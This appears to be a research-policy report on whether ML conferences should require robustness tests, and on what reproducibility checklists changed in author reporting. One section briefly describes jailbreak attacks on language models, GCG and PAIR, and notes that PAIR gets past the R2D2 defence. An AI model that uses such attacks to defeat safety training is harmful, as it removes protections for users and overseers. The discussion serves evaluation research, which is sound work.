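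That makes the proposal easy to adopt but limits what it can reveal. Authors can describe only the conditions they tested, so A's 60% would stay hidden if they had never measured it. Oh also argues that awareness without enforcement changes nothing, which is a reason to doubt a prompt that authors can answer with a vague sentence. Requiring a number, such as the share of datasets on which the new method wins, would be harder to evade and would still take only minutes.

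Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, propose a card for tests of generalisation, which in their usage includes robustness. Authors mark each experiment on five scales:

| Scale | Options |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness |
| Type of generalisation | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness |
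| Type of shift | In the inputs, in the labels, in both, or assumed |
| Source of the shift | Natural, natural data split on purpose, partly generated, fully generated |
| Where the shift occurs | Between training and test data, or between other stages of building a model |

"Compositional" means combining known parts in new ways, and "intrinsic" means testing whether a model has really learned the task. For a language model trained on news and tested on medical notes, authors would mark a practical test across domains, with a natural shift in the inputs between training and testing. Authors can make the card with a free online tool and put it in the paper or the appendix.

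The most valuable option is "assumed", for authors who say they are testing generalisation but haven't examined how the test data relate to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that the share of assumed shifts had grown over the previous few years. They attribute this growth to huge training collections that are often not public. More than 20% of the studies with a practical motivation used artificially split or fully generated data, so their results may have little bearing on practical use. A card lets readers spot both problems quickly.

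The card doesn't record scores, however, so A could include a correctly completed card and mention the 60% only deep in an appendix. The card is also voluntary, and researchers who already ran the tests are the most likely to use it. If a venue made it compulsory, a blank card would be informative. Adding a column for scores would help even more.

Beyer and colleagues go furthest, proposing that organisers write mandatory guidelines for each subfield and that reviewers consistently reject papers that ignore them. This would reverse the current approach at NeurIPS, where reviewers should seldom reject a paper for answering "no" on the checklist. They favour separate guidelines because they think authors will not take a general rule seriously if it is unrealistic or irrelevant to their work.

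Their advice on language-model safety shows how specific such guidelines could be, since almost none of it would make sense for a paper on traffic forecasting. Authors who compare attacks should give each the same budget, or compare the budgets needed to reach the same success rate. Anyone proposing a safeguard should report how often it makes a model refuse harmless requests, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Since researchers have not settled on one automatic judge, authors should report results from several and check about 100 verdicts by hand.

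Medical-imaging researchers reached a similar view out of concern for reproducibility. *The MICCAI Hackathon on reproducibility, diversity, and selection of papers* (Balsiger, Jungo et al., 2021) collects proposals for MICCAI, the main conference in their field. They include a reproducibility chair who would adapt the checklist to medical imaging, separate evaluation advice for tasks such as classifying and reconstructing images, and reference code for the usual measures, supplied by the society behind the conference. This code would make a compulsory test easier to run and its results easier to compare.

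### Why the content of a rule matters

Two rules that both sound moderate can require very different amounts of computing. Training the twelve models in a hypothetical image classification paper takes 120 GPU-hours, at 10 GPU-hours per model. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors used for machine learning.

One venue requires authors to test every model on 75 corrupted copies of the test set, perhaps 15 kinds of noise, blur and weather at five strengths each. Each test takes 0.02 GPU-hours, so a paper with 12 models needs 12 × 75 × 0.02 = 18 more GPU-hours. Another venue requires four more seeds for every model. Each new seed means training from scratch, which takes 10 GPU-hours, so the same paper needs 12 × 4 × 10 = 480 more GPU-hours.

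| Rule | Extra GPU-hours | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 0 | 120 | 0% |
| 75 corrupted test sets | 18 | 138 | 15% |
| Four more seeds for the two main models | 80 | 200 | 67% |
| Four more seeds for every model | 480 | 600 | 400% |
| Every seed of every model on every corrupted set | 570 | 690 | 475% |

A group with 200 GPU-hours could easily run the tests on corrupted data, or add seeds for its two main models. If the venue required five seeds for every model, each model would take 50 hours and the group could run only four of the twelve. It would probably drop some of the rival methods, so the comparison would be less informative even though each result would be more reliable.

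More generally, let training take $c$ hours per model and each test $e$ hours. Then $m$ extra tests cost less than $s$ extra seeds when

$$me < sc.$$

In the example, the two sides are 1.5 and 40 hours per model. The gap grows with training time, so a rule about seeds is hardest on people who train large models.

The order can reverse for researchers who study finished language models, because they may not train anything. For them, another seed may only mean generating each answer again, while a strong attack takes much more computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate this computation in forward passes, each a single run of the model's calculations. GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that defeats a model's safety training, takes 256,000 passes per prompt at its usual settings. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, takes up to about 60,000. Checking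 whether a model refuses a harmless request takes one answer, or about 500 passes if the answer has 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). These figures leave out the computation needed to judge the answers, and some passes take more computation than others, but the differences are large enough to make the order clear.

Requiring every paper to report results from several random seeds would therefore add a lot of work for the image researchers but little for those studying finished models. Requiring every paper to test against a strong attack could have the opposite effect.

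Authors also need to know about the requirement early enough to run the tests. On four GPUs, the 18 extra GPU-hours take an afternoon and the 480 take five days. Authors who first read the rules on the night of the deadline won't have time for either. Balsiger and colleagues recommended showing authors the checklist when they register their intention to submit, and letting them update their answers later. They wanted more complete reporting, but early notice would help even more if the rule required experiments.

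### Groups with little money

The example above supports the objection that mandatory tests would favour rich laboratories, but the objection applies much more to extra seeds and strong attacks than to tests of a finished image model. A venue could limit required tests to a share of the computing used for a paper's main experiments. With a limit of 20%, the authors in the example would run the corrupted tests but not the extra seeds. A small group would then have to use less computing for tests than a large one.

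Venues could also excuse authors who lack the computing resources for a test, as NeurIPS does for error bars. Any author could make this claim, but item 8 of the checklist makes it easier to judge, because authors should report the computing needed for each run. If a paper reports that twelve models took 10 GPU-hours each, a reviewer can work out that four more seeds per model would have taken 480 GPU-hours and that testing on corrupted data would have taken very few.

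The organisers could instead run the tests themselves. In *Shift happens*, a workshop project on image models, researchers contributed tests and the organisers promised to run current and future models on them and publish the results as scorecards. This spares authors the computing and stops them from choosing tests that favour their models. But the organisers would have to do the computing and would need a working copy of every model. That is feasible for a workshop's benchmark but would be very difficult for more than 21,000 submissions to NeurIPS.

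Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new benchmark should include a small, fixed subset for early experiments, and that authors should use the full set for their main claims. This would reduce the resources needed to try out ideas, though not those needed for the final test. They acknowledge the risk that reviewers will start to accept results on the subset as enough.

### Papers that a test does not fit

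Some papers have nothing to test. NeurIPS (2026) has authors choose one of five contribution types and tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments. For "use-inspired" papers, which address a particular real-world need, it says authors may need to measure robustness "depending on the use case". "Concept and feasibility" papers may present ideas too broad to validate fully in one paper. Requiring robustness tests of every paper would conflict with at least some of this guidance.

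NeurIPS could instead set different requirements for different types of paper, but the types are too broad to determine a test. It expects most submissions to fall under "general", which covers everything from image generators to methods for tabular data. Authors also choose the type themselves, so if one type required a demanding test and another did not, some would choose the type without it.

Subfield guidelines would fit better, as Beyer and colleagues argue, but someone would have to write dozens of them, settle disputes and keep them updated. A paper on medical chatbots might fall under several. It would be more practical to start by requiring tests only in a few subfields that already have an accepted benchmark, and asking everyone else which conditions they tested and why. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise conclude that auditors cannot rely on one fixed procedure, because a test that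 suits one system may not suit another.

### Tuning methods to the test

If every paper must report the same test, authors will design methods that do well on it. This is worrying because, for years, researchers have published defences against adversarial inputs that did well against known attacks, and others have then defeated them with stronger attacks. Some of these defences only disrupted the gradients that attackers used to search for harmful inputs. The inputs still existed, and attackers could find them by searching differently.

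In a 2020 talk at the CMU Robotics Institute, a speaker reported that 13 defences recently proposed at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS could all be evaded and offered almost no improvement over undefended models. These papers had passed review, so requiring a test against a standard attack would probably not have stopped many of them.

The same thing has happened with language models. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a defence that trains a model to withstand GCG. The model also resists other attacks that try to make it produce the same opening words as GCG does, but PAIR, which relies much less on those words, can still succeed. If a venue had required tests against GCG alone, R2D2 would have looked much safer than it was.

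Requiring an attack designed for the particular defence is better in principle, but authors have little reason to try hard to break their own method, and reviewers can't easily tell a serious attempt from a token one. A venue could ask authors to list the attacks they tried and how much compute each used. Outsiders in a re-testing track have a stronger reason to find an attack that works.

The objection is weaker for shifts that nobody controls. Fog does not change in response to a new method, so a model tuned to handle fog is better in fog, provided that the simulated fog is realistic, but it may be no better in snow. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new held-out test data regularly, perhaps every quarter, which would make tuning to particular examples harder. They also cite a study in which designs developed on one dataset often kept their advantage on shifted data, so work aimed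 at a single test isn't always wasted.

### Reviewers' time

Requiring robustness tests gives reviewers more to read. If one reviewer spent 20 minutes on the robustness results of each of the 21,575 papers submitted to the NeurIPS main track in 2025, the total would be about 7,200 hours. If nobody read the results, authors could soon learn that careless tests go unnoticed. Reviewers don't have to read appendices, so a compulsory one might go unread before the decision. NeurIPS is also inconsistent about how reviewers should use its checklist. On the checklist page, it tells authors that reviewers will treat the checklist as a factor in their evaluation, but in the handbook it tells reviewers to "feel free" to use it.

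Reviewers could read a short table in a fixed format much faster than an appendix, especially if it were in the main paper. The table might even save them some work. ACL Rolling Review notes that its checklist answers questions reviewers would otherwise ask authors after reading the paper. A program could also check that authors had filled in every cell, leaving reviewers to judge whether the tests suited the claims.

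Reviewers could examine the tests in accepted papers only, which would cut the total to about 1,800 hours. But a weakness found then would not affect the decision unless the venue made acceptance conditional on that check.

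## What reproducibility checklists changed

There is no conference-wide robustness requirement to study, so the nearest evidence concerns reproducibility checklists, which large conferences began to adopt in 2019. Three studies have examined what authors reported after that, mainly about code, data and experimental details. These studies can show how authors respond to a list of questions, but not whether authors would test a method on shifted data if a conference asked them to.

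### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The first was a code policy under which the organisers expected, but did not require, authors to release their code by the final-version deadline if their accepted paper contained a new algorithm. The second was a reproducibility challenge in which volunteers signed up to re-test 173 accepted papers. The third was a checklist that authors had to complete at submission and again with the final version.

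Code became much more common between those two dates.

| Conference | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in final version |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | – | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 40% | 74.4% |

The first column covers every submission and the second only accepted papers, so part of the rise, though probably a small part, could come from reviewers choosing papers that already had code. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) reports that 43% of the ICML papers that were later accepted had code at submission, so selection explains about 7 points of the 31-point rise there. Most authors who added code apparently did so after acceptance, which is when NeurIPS expected it.

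The code policies, or a general habit of sharing code, probably explain more of the increase in code sharing at NeurIPS than the checklist does. ICML did not adapt the checklist until 2020, but its code-sharing rate had already reached 67% in 2019, when it had only a code policy.

Reviewers recorded that authors had provided code in 5,298 cases, and that they had looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. When NeurIPS asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had been useful for evaluating submissions, 34% said yes. Those reviewers also gave higher scores, but this may only be because better papers come with more informative checklists, or because generous reviewers rate both more favorably. A checklist can also be useful to a reviewer without having changed the paper.

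The checklist answers about error bars bear on robustness evaluation. Authors said they had clearly defined the measure or statistics they reported in 87% of submissions, yet they judged that error bars did not apply to 36%. Only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory, so even if all of those were marked "not applicable", authors gave the same answer for roughly another 27% that were mainly about something else. Organisers can use a checklist to discover an attitude like this, but authors can comply by answering "not applicable" without reconsidering it.

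Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. Such evidence would have been almost impossible to get, because three measures started in the same year and there was no comparison group.

### Language research in 2020 and 2021

Magnusson and colleagues studied a similar checklist at natural language processing conferences. They collected authors' answers from EMNLP 2020 and from EMNLP, NAACL and ACL in 2021. Excluding papers that were withdrawn or rejected without review left 10,405 submissions. The checklist had up to 19 items, covering such things as computing equipment, the number of training runs and the division of data into training and test sets. Except at NAACL, authors had to answer every item, but they could truthfully answer "no". Reviewers saw the answers, but readers of the published papers did not.

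Magnusson and colleagues tested whether reporting had improved by comparing accepted papers with 50 EMNLP 2018 papers that an earlier team, including Smith and Dodge, had checked by hand. Reporting was higher in the later papers on eight of the ten items that both sources covered.

This comparison probably overstates the rise, because the earlier figures come from people reading papers and the later ones from authors describing their own. Suppose 40% of papers included some detail in both 2018 and 2020. People checking the 2018 papers by hand would find 40%. If a fifth of the authors who left the detail out in 2020 still answered "yes", perhaps because they misread the item or planned to add the detail later, the checklist would show 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52%, an apparent rise of 12 points even though reporting had not changed. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers could confirm only some of the authors'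 claims to have provided code.

The older sample is also small, at 50 papers, so a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. One bias, however, understates the rise. The 2018 sample contained only papers with experiments, while the later figures include some papers to which the items don't apply, which lowers their share of "yes" answers. Even so, a rise on eight items out of ten is hard to attribute entirely to error. The checklist may not have caused it, since the habits of the field were changing anyway.

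After the initial rise, reporting seems to have stalled. Apart from two oddities that probably came from changes to the form, no item's answers differed by more than 6.6 points between conferences, and the largest differences averaged 2.2 points. But the four conferences span only about a year, which is little time for habits to change.

The wording of the checklist item closest to robustness evaluation changed between conferences. At EMNLP 2020, authors had to say whether they reported expected performance, or its mean and variance, as a function of how many settings they had tried. A year later, the item accepted any summary statistics, such as a mean, a variance or error bars. The share of "yes" answers differed by 27.3 points between the two versions, far more than for any item whose wording stayed the same. Across all four conferences, authors answered "yes" to this item for fewer than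 half of submissions. Tracking robustness reporting through a checklist therefore requires fixed wording, because a change in wording could look like a change in behaviour.

### Did fuller reporting help authors?

Submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of "yes" answers and found that this number explained 53% of the variation in acceptance rates between groups. The result is little help in predicting whether any one paper will be accepted, because averaging over a group removes most of the effect of other factors. For a typical checklist item, submissions with a "yes" had an acceptance rate only 0.9 percentage points above average.

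The pattern also doesn't show that reviewers reward disclosure, because careful researchers probably write better papers and report more. If reviewers had been counting the answers, submissions with "yes" on every item should have done best, but they fell below the trend. Acceptance rates also varied with the type of paper. Submissions with newly collected data had an acceptance rate 5.1 points lower than the rest, and those that answered "yes" to describing how the data was collected had a lower rate than average.

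Reviewers rated submissions with linked code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, the largest gap for any item, but those submissions were accepted at nearly the same rate as submissions without code. Reviewers apparently gave the code little weight in their decisions. At NeurIPS 2019, by contrast, Pineau and colleagues found that papers with code received higher scores. The association was statistically significant, but with thousands of papers even a small difference can be significant.

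Reporting a robustness test is riskier for authors than releasing code, which risks little beyond some embarrassment, because the test may reveal that their method fails. If reviewers barely reward releasing code, a checklist alone seems unlikely to make reporting robustness tests worthwhile.

### Eleven years at five conferences

The largest study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), examined the papers themselves instead of relying on authors' answers. It covered all 56,800 main papers published at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI (another general AI conference) and NeurIPS from 2014 to 2024. After excluding purely theoretical work, it recorded which of seven kinds of information each of the remaining 52,328 papers contained.

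| Variable | What counted as "yes" | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | A labelled algorithm or code-like steps | 94.0% |
| Open code | A link to the method's code, or a clear statement of its release | 92.9% |
| Open datasets | A well-known public dataset, or a link or full citation to one | 96.3% |
| Dataset splits | How the authors divided the data for training and testing | 81.5% |
| Hardware | A specific processor or comparable detail | 96.4% |
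| Software | Named components with version numbers | 81.3% |
| Experiment set-up | Concrete training settings in the main text | 86.2% |

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the papers. For each variable, they gave it a definition with examples of what did and did not count, and asked for a verdict and a supporting quotation. They refined these instructions on 400 papers that people had already labelled, then labelled another 160 randomly chosen papers to check the results.

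The F1 scores in the table come from that check. They combine precision $P$, the share of the model's "yes" verdicts that were right, with recall $R$, the share of true cases it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

For experiment set-up, recall was 99% but precision was only 76%, so about a quarter of the papers that the model classified as reporting their set-up did not report it. If such errors are equally common every year, they distort the estimated level of reporting more than the trend.

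In one NeurIPS paper from 2022, the model marked code as released because the printed checklist answer was "Yes", but the human reader found no code. Such mistakes can happen only after a conference starts printing checklists, so they would make checklists look more effective than they are.

Documentation improved between 2014 and 2024. The share of papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, the share using open datasets from 68% to 91%, and the share documenting at least five of the seven variables from 8% to 43%.

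Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They did not re-run any experiments for this. They took two success rates from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, who tried to replicate 30 highly cited studies: 86% for papers that shared code and data, and 33% for papers that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers were in the first group and 27% in the second, so the estimate is

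$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64.$$

The 86% is six successes out of seven, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 97%. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain and note that the replications did not examine whether claims held on new data. Even if 64% is right, it does not measure how many of those results are robust.

### Slopes before and after

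To see whether the checklists had contributed, Coakley and colleagues drew two trend lines for every variable at every conference, one for the years before the checklist and one for the years from its introduction onwards. Each line's slope is the average change in percentage points per year. They reasoned that if checklists worked, the second slope should be steeper than the first.

That was true of 15 of the 35 pairs. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, there would be at least 15 such pairs 84% of the time ($p = 0.84$), so this is no evidence that checklists sped up the improvement. Reporting had also been improving for several years before the first checklist. Coakley and colleagues suggest that conferences may have introduced checklists in response to the same movement towards open science that was already changing papers.

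The total conceals large differences between conferences.

| Conference | Start | Years after | Variables it asked about | Slopes that rose | Hardware slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 6 | 6 | 5 of 7 | 0.81, 11.74 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4 | 6 | 1 of 7 | 1.05, 1.92 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4 | 7 | 4 of 7 | −0.34, 1.23 |
| ICLR | 2022 | 3 | 2 | 3 of 7 | 1.62, 2.17 |
| ICML | 2023 | 2 | 5 | 2 of 7 | 1.56, 7.35 |

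Five rising slopes out of seven is weak evidence by itself, since seven coin tosses give at least five heads 23% of the time. But the count ignores how much each slope changed. Hardware reporting at NeurIPS accelerated by almost 11 points a year and counts as one success, while open code at AAAI counts as one failure for slowing from 4.47 to 4.42 points a year, which is practically no change. When Coakley and colleagues pooled all the papers and split them at 2019, five of the seven slopes rose. Pooling gives NeurIPS more weight because it published a third of the papers.

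The conferences also had different rules. ICLR never had a checklist, only an optional reproducibility statement, and its guidance covered just code and datasets. Excluding ICLR still doesn't show that checklists helped, because only 12 of the remaining 28 slopes rose. Across all the conferences, slopes rose in 12 of the 26 cases where a conference asked about the variable (46%) and in 3 of the 9 where it didn't (33%). The gap is in the direction one would expect if checklists helped, but with only nine cases in the second group, it could easily be chance.

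### Why the test could miss an effect

Some slopes had to fall because usage can't exceed 100%. Across all five conferences, the use of open datasets was growing by 3.48 percentage points a year before 2019. At that pace, it would have risen from 68% in 2014 to about 103% in 2024. The fair comparison is with the number of slopes that would have risen without any checklist, which is probably below half when several practices are already common. But the limit doesn't explain every fall, since open code still had plenty of room to grow and its slope fell at four of the five conferences.

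ICML's "after" period covers only 2023 and 2024, so its slope is the difference between those two years. For a variable near 50%, ordinary variation in which papers got in could move that difference by a point or two. The change in ICML's slope for experiment set-up, from −0.02 to −0.78, is well within that range. NeurIPS has the longest record after its checklist and the most rising slopes, but one conference is too few to establish a pattern.

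The test would be weak even if the 35 slopes were independent. At least 23 would have to rise for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, and if checklists gave each slope a 60% chance of rising, the test would detect this only about 30% of the time. The slopes are not independent, because the same researchers publish at all five conferences, and those who share code may well describe their software too. The 35 slopes therefore contain less information than 35 separate experiments would.

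A more basic problem is that a checklist could work at once. Imagine that 40% of papers report some detail, then 42%, 44% and 46% in the following years. A checklist arrives and the figure jumps to 68%, followed by 70%, 72% and 74%. The checklist has added 20 points to what the old trend would have produced, but the slope is two points a year in both periods, so the test records no improvement. A fuller model would separate the two effects:

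$$y_t = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma D_t + \delta D_t (t - t_0).$$

Here $y_t$ is the share of papers reporting the detail in year $t$, $t_0$ is the checklist's first year, and $D_t$ is 0 before that year and 1 from then on. $\beta$ is the slope before the checklist, $\gamma$ is the immediate jump, and $\delta$ is the change in slope. Coakley and colleagues test only whether $\delta$ is positive. In the example, $\gamma$ is 20 and $\delta$ is zero.

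Some evidence suggests that real jumps occurred. At the language conferences, reporting appeared to rise and then stay level. At NeurIPS, the share of final papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019 by the organisers' count, yet Coakley and colleagues' two trend lines for code there have almost identical slopes, 5.04 and 4.91. A jump between 2018 and 2019 would fall in the gap between the lines, so the slopes would not show it. Because the two sources measure code differently, the annual rates in Coakley and colleagues' own data would be a better check.

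Checklists could also have affected papers in the "before" periods. A researcher who filled in the NeurIPS checklist in 2019 might report the same details at ICML the next year, which would make ICML's earlier slope steeper and any later acceleration harder to see. Some of the dates are also debatable. NeurIPS tried out its checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers, and Pineau and colleagues report that ICML adapted it in 2020, three years before the slope test's start date for ICML.

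Finally, authors may have reported details in places the study did not count. Conferences with strict page limits encourage authors to move details to an appendix, but Coakley and colleagues did not examine separate supplementary files, and for experiment set-up they credited only details in the main text. An author who responded to a checklist by listing every training setting in an appendix would therefore count as not having reported them.

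These problems do not undermine the finding about timing, because reporting clearly began to improve before the checklists. However, they make the null result much less informative. It counts against the idea that checklists sped up improvement in every kind of reporting at every conference, but it is compatible with a sizeable one-off gain or a large effect on a few items.

### Hardware at NeurIPS

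Hardware is the best candidate for such an item. Its slope rose at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the rise was 11.74 points a year, or roughly 59 points from 2019 to 2024. The model's verdicts on hardware were 97.5% accurate in the check, so misreadings are unlikely to explain much of the increase.

The checklist is a plausible cause, but other explanations remain. The growth in hardware reporting also sped up slightly at ICLR, which didn't ask about hardware, and only modestly at AAAI and IJCAI, which did. Perhaps NeurIPS authors took the question more seriously because their answers appeared with the paper. Authors may also have begun to put appendices in the same file as the paper, where the model could find details it would previously have missed. Comparing papers with and without an attached appendix would help separate these possibilities.

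Even if the checklist caused all of the improvement in hardware reporting, that is about the easiest thing it could have changed. Authors know which processors they used and can say so in one sentence, at no risk to the paper. Testing on shifted data requires a new experiment, and its result can count against the paper. The improvement in hardware reporting is therefore a reason to expect that authors will answer simple factual questions about their tests, such as how many seeds they used, but a much weaker reason to expect them to run more tests.

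### Error bars and seeds

None of the seven variables measures robustness testing. A paper could satisfy all of them after one training run on one dataset, with no test on shifted data or against an attacker. Coakley and colleagues' full set of instructions covered 20 variables, none of which concerned robustness.

Coakley and colleagues estimated that feeding all 56,800 papers to the model would cost about $222, excluding the cost of its output, so another group could afford to use it to find out whether each paper tested its method on data from a different source. The hard part would be checking the model's answers. Papers describe such tests in many ways, and researchers would need enough hand-labelled examples to tell whether the model recognised them. For their own study, they dropped seven of the original variables because one of the two possible answers was too rare for a reliable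 check.

The closest available measure is how often authors report the variation in their results. Researchers counted this in different ways for papers from 2017, before NeurIPS introduced its checklist.

| Papers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017, all 194 papers | The phrase "confidence interval" | 6% |
| NeurIPS 2017, 121 papers on supervised learning | Confidence intervals for performance | 32% |
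| NeurIPS 2017, the same 121 papers | A formal test of the new method against its rivals | 3% |

The ICLR count comes from *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), which used a text search and so missed papers that show error bars without using the phrase. For the NeurIPS count, in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), Király, Mateen and Sonabend had at least two people read each paper and found that none of the papers with intervals explained how they were calculated. The different counting methods probably explain much of the gap between 6% and 32% in the same year. To show a trend, researchers would have to repeat either count with the same method on papers published since the checklists began.

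Some results also lack error bars in graph learning, which develops methods for network data, such as molecules or social connections. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract results from 885 peer-reviewed papers in the field, and needed separate rules for comparing two results when one or both lacked a standard deviation. Ritzert assumed four runs where the number was unavailable.

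In *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020*, Varoquaux describes a survey that asked authors how they used random seeds. The answers reflect practice at about the time the first checklist appeared, so repeating the questions now would show whether authors run more seeds or only report them more often.

Error bars alone would not make the comparisons in graph learning fair. Ritzert found that 67.1% of the papers analysed included at least one result for which another paper had already published a significantly better score with the same method. Many of these results were probably for older methods and had been tuned badly or copied from an outdated table. Repeating such a comparison with ten seeds would measure its random variation more precisely but would not make it fair.

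## Whether authors' answers are true and how venues can check

Some of the evidence on checklists comes from authors' own descriptions of their papers, which may be wrong. A rule can change the answer on the form, the text of the paper or the work behind it. Suppose a conference asks, "Did you test your method on shifted data?", and model A scores 94% on the standard test but would score 60% on shifted data. Its authors can tick "yes" in a second and add a sentence about such a test in a few minutes. Running the test takes computing time and would produce a lower score, which they would prefer not to have.

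Venues can easily check that a form is complete, because submission software can automatically reject a blank one. Checking an answer against the paper is harder, because a reviewer has to find the right passage first. Experiments are the hardest to check, because almost nobody can see what the authors ran on their own computers. A rule can therefore lead authors to answer "yes" without changing their papers or experiments.

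A rule can also make papers more informative without new experiments. If authors ran five seeds but reported only the average, a question about seeds may prompt them to add the spread.

### False and careless answers

The best evidence of false answers concerns code. According to Magnusson and colleagues, authors claimed that code was available for 38.8% of submissions to NeurIPS 2019, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7% of submissions. Nearly three in ten claims went unconfirmed. If authors in language research overclaimed at the same rate, the share of submissions there that link to code would be about 33%, not the claimed 45.9%.

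An unconfirmed claim isn't necessarily false. Reviewers may have overlooked a file in the supplementary material. Comments on the language-research checklists show that some authors there answered "yes" because they planned to release their code later, and some authors here may have done the same. But a single reviewer's word was enough for confirmation, and many of the reviewers who noted that a paper came with code never looked at it, so the check mostly established that code had been provided. Pineau and colleagues listed the accuracy of authors' answers to each question as an open problem. Code is one of the easier items to verify, and a false "yes" about error bars would take more reading to catch.

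Magnusson and colleagues found signs of carelessness too. Acceptance rates were generally higher for submissions with more "yes" answers, but the 664 submissions with "yes" for every item had acceptance rates 3.3 to 9.9 points below average, depending on the conference. The researchers' explanation is that authors had to complete the form to submit, and giving the same answer throughout was the quickest way to do so. At NAACL 2021, where authors could skip items, 89 submissions had every item blank, and their acceptance rate was 24.1 points below average.

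The checklist included an attention check, an item about whether the paper clearly described its model or method. Almost every author should answer "yes", so the item can expose someone who ticks "no" for every item but not someone who ticks "yes" for every item.

All-"yes" papers may have been accepted less often partly because only papers with newly collected data could truthfully answer "yes" to every item, and such papers had lower acceptance rates anyway. From the rates that Magnusson and colleagues report, a paper with new data would be expected to fall about 2.8 points below average, while the all-"yes" papers were about 7.4 points below. Carelessness could explain much of the rest, though some authors who answered "yes" throughout had surely done everything on the list.

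Most authors seem to have answered more carefully. Fewer than one in ten gave the same answer to every question. For about 650 submissions, authors admitted that they had not described how they collected new data, an admission they would not have made if they were only trying to look good.

### Publishing the answers

The easiest check is to publish the completed checklist with the paper, as NeurIPS and the main language conferences now do. Magnusson and colleagues recommended this because it makes authors accountable and shows readers where to find each detail. Somebody still has to compare the answers with the paper.

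*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined all 3,124 checklists published with papers from EMNLP 2025. To the researchers' knowledge, authors knew when they submitted that their answers would become public. More than half still disregarded the question about the risks of their work, though authors complied more with the questions about reproducibility. The researchers blame the form for giving authors no incentive to reflect on risks.

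Making the answers public therefore did not lead most authors to discuss risks. It may still have made their answers more truthful, since a false "yes" is more embarrassing than a visible "no". Testing that would require comparing the accuracy of public and private answers to the same questions. Publication also let outsiders carry out the study, whereas Magnusson and colleagues needed permission from conference organisers to see the earlier answers.

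### Badges and artifact evaluation

A venue can also check that the code exists. NAACL 2022 awarded an Open Source Code badge to authors who submitted a link to their code, and verified that the code was available. Authors took part for 24.3% of papers, well below the 45.9% whose authors claimed to link to code at the earlier conferences. The badge was optional, so the gap doesn't measure dishonesty.

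Artifact evaluation goes further. Assigned reviewers inspect or run the code and data behind a paper, usually after the conference has accepted it. Systems and security conferences have used it for years, often with badges from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Keahey, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science*, describe five common ones:

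| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The code and data are in a permanent public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The code runs and does what the authors describe |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | Others can easily adapt it |
| Results Reproduced | An independent team got the main results with the authors' code |
| Results Replicated | An independent team got them with code of its own |

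Only the last two compare the reported numbers with new ones. A paper with working code can earn the "Functional" badge even if its published numbers came from a different, luckier run.

Reviewing artifacts is slow. At SC21, a supercomputing conference, reviewers spent an average of 13 hours on each artifact and 40 to 50 hours in total. At that rate, having one reviewer check each of the 5,290 papers in the NeurIPS 2025 main track would take about 69,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work. Many machine-learning papers would take less time because supercomputing experiments are unusually hard to set up, but some would need more computing power than any reviewer has.

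Time is also short. In 2024, two systems conferences run by USENIX gave authors 12 days after acceptance to prepare their artifacts and reviewers 16 days to evaluate them. Reviewers are also hard to recruit, because they get little or no credit for the work, while authors earn badges. Keahey and colleagues add that it is often unclear when a result counts as reproduced. If a paper reports 94% without error bars and the reviewer gets 92.5%, the reviewer can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or a real failure to reproduce the result.

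The evidence on whether artifact evaluation improves papers is mixed. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) summarises a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers had artifacts, and 44% of those artifacts ran successfully, so about 18% of the papers had working code. Introducing artifact evaluation brought no statistically significant improvement in whether artifacts were available or whether they ran. Keahey and colleagues report that a study of 744 such papers, apparently the same study, took about 10,000 processor-hours and eight person-years.

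The second, more favourable source is *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026), a review of 83 papers on microarchitectural side-channel attacks from eight security and computer-architecture conferences between 2014 and 2024. These attacks recover secrets such as encryption keys from traces that a program leaves in a processor, for example in its timing. Code became more available as artifact evaluation spread, and the researchers think evaluation contributed. Over the whole period, however, 49.4% of the papers came with no code and another 24.1% with only part of it.

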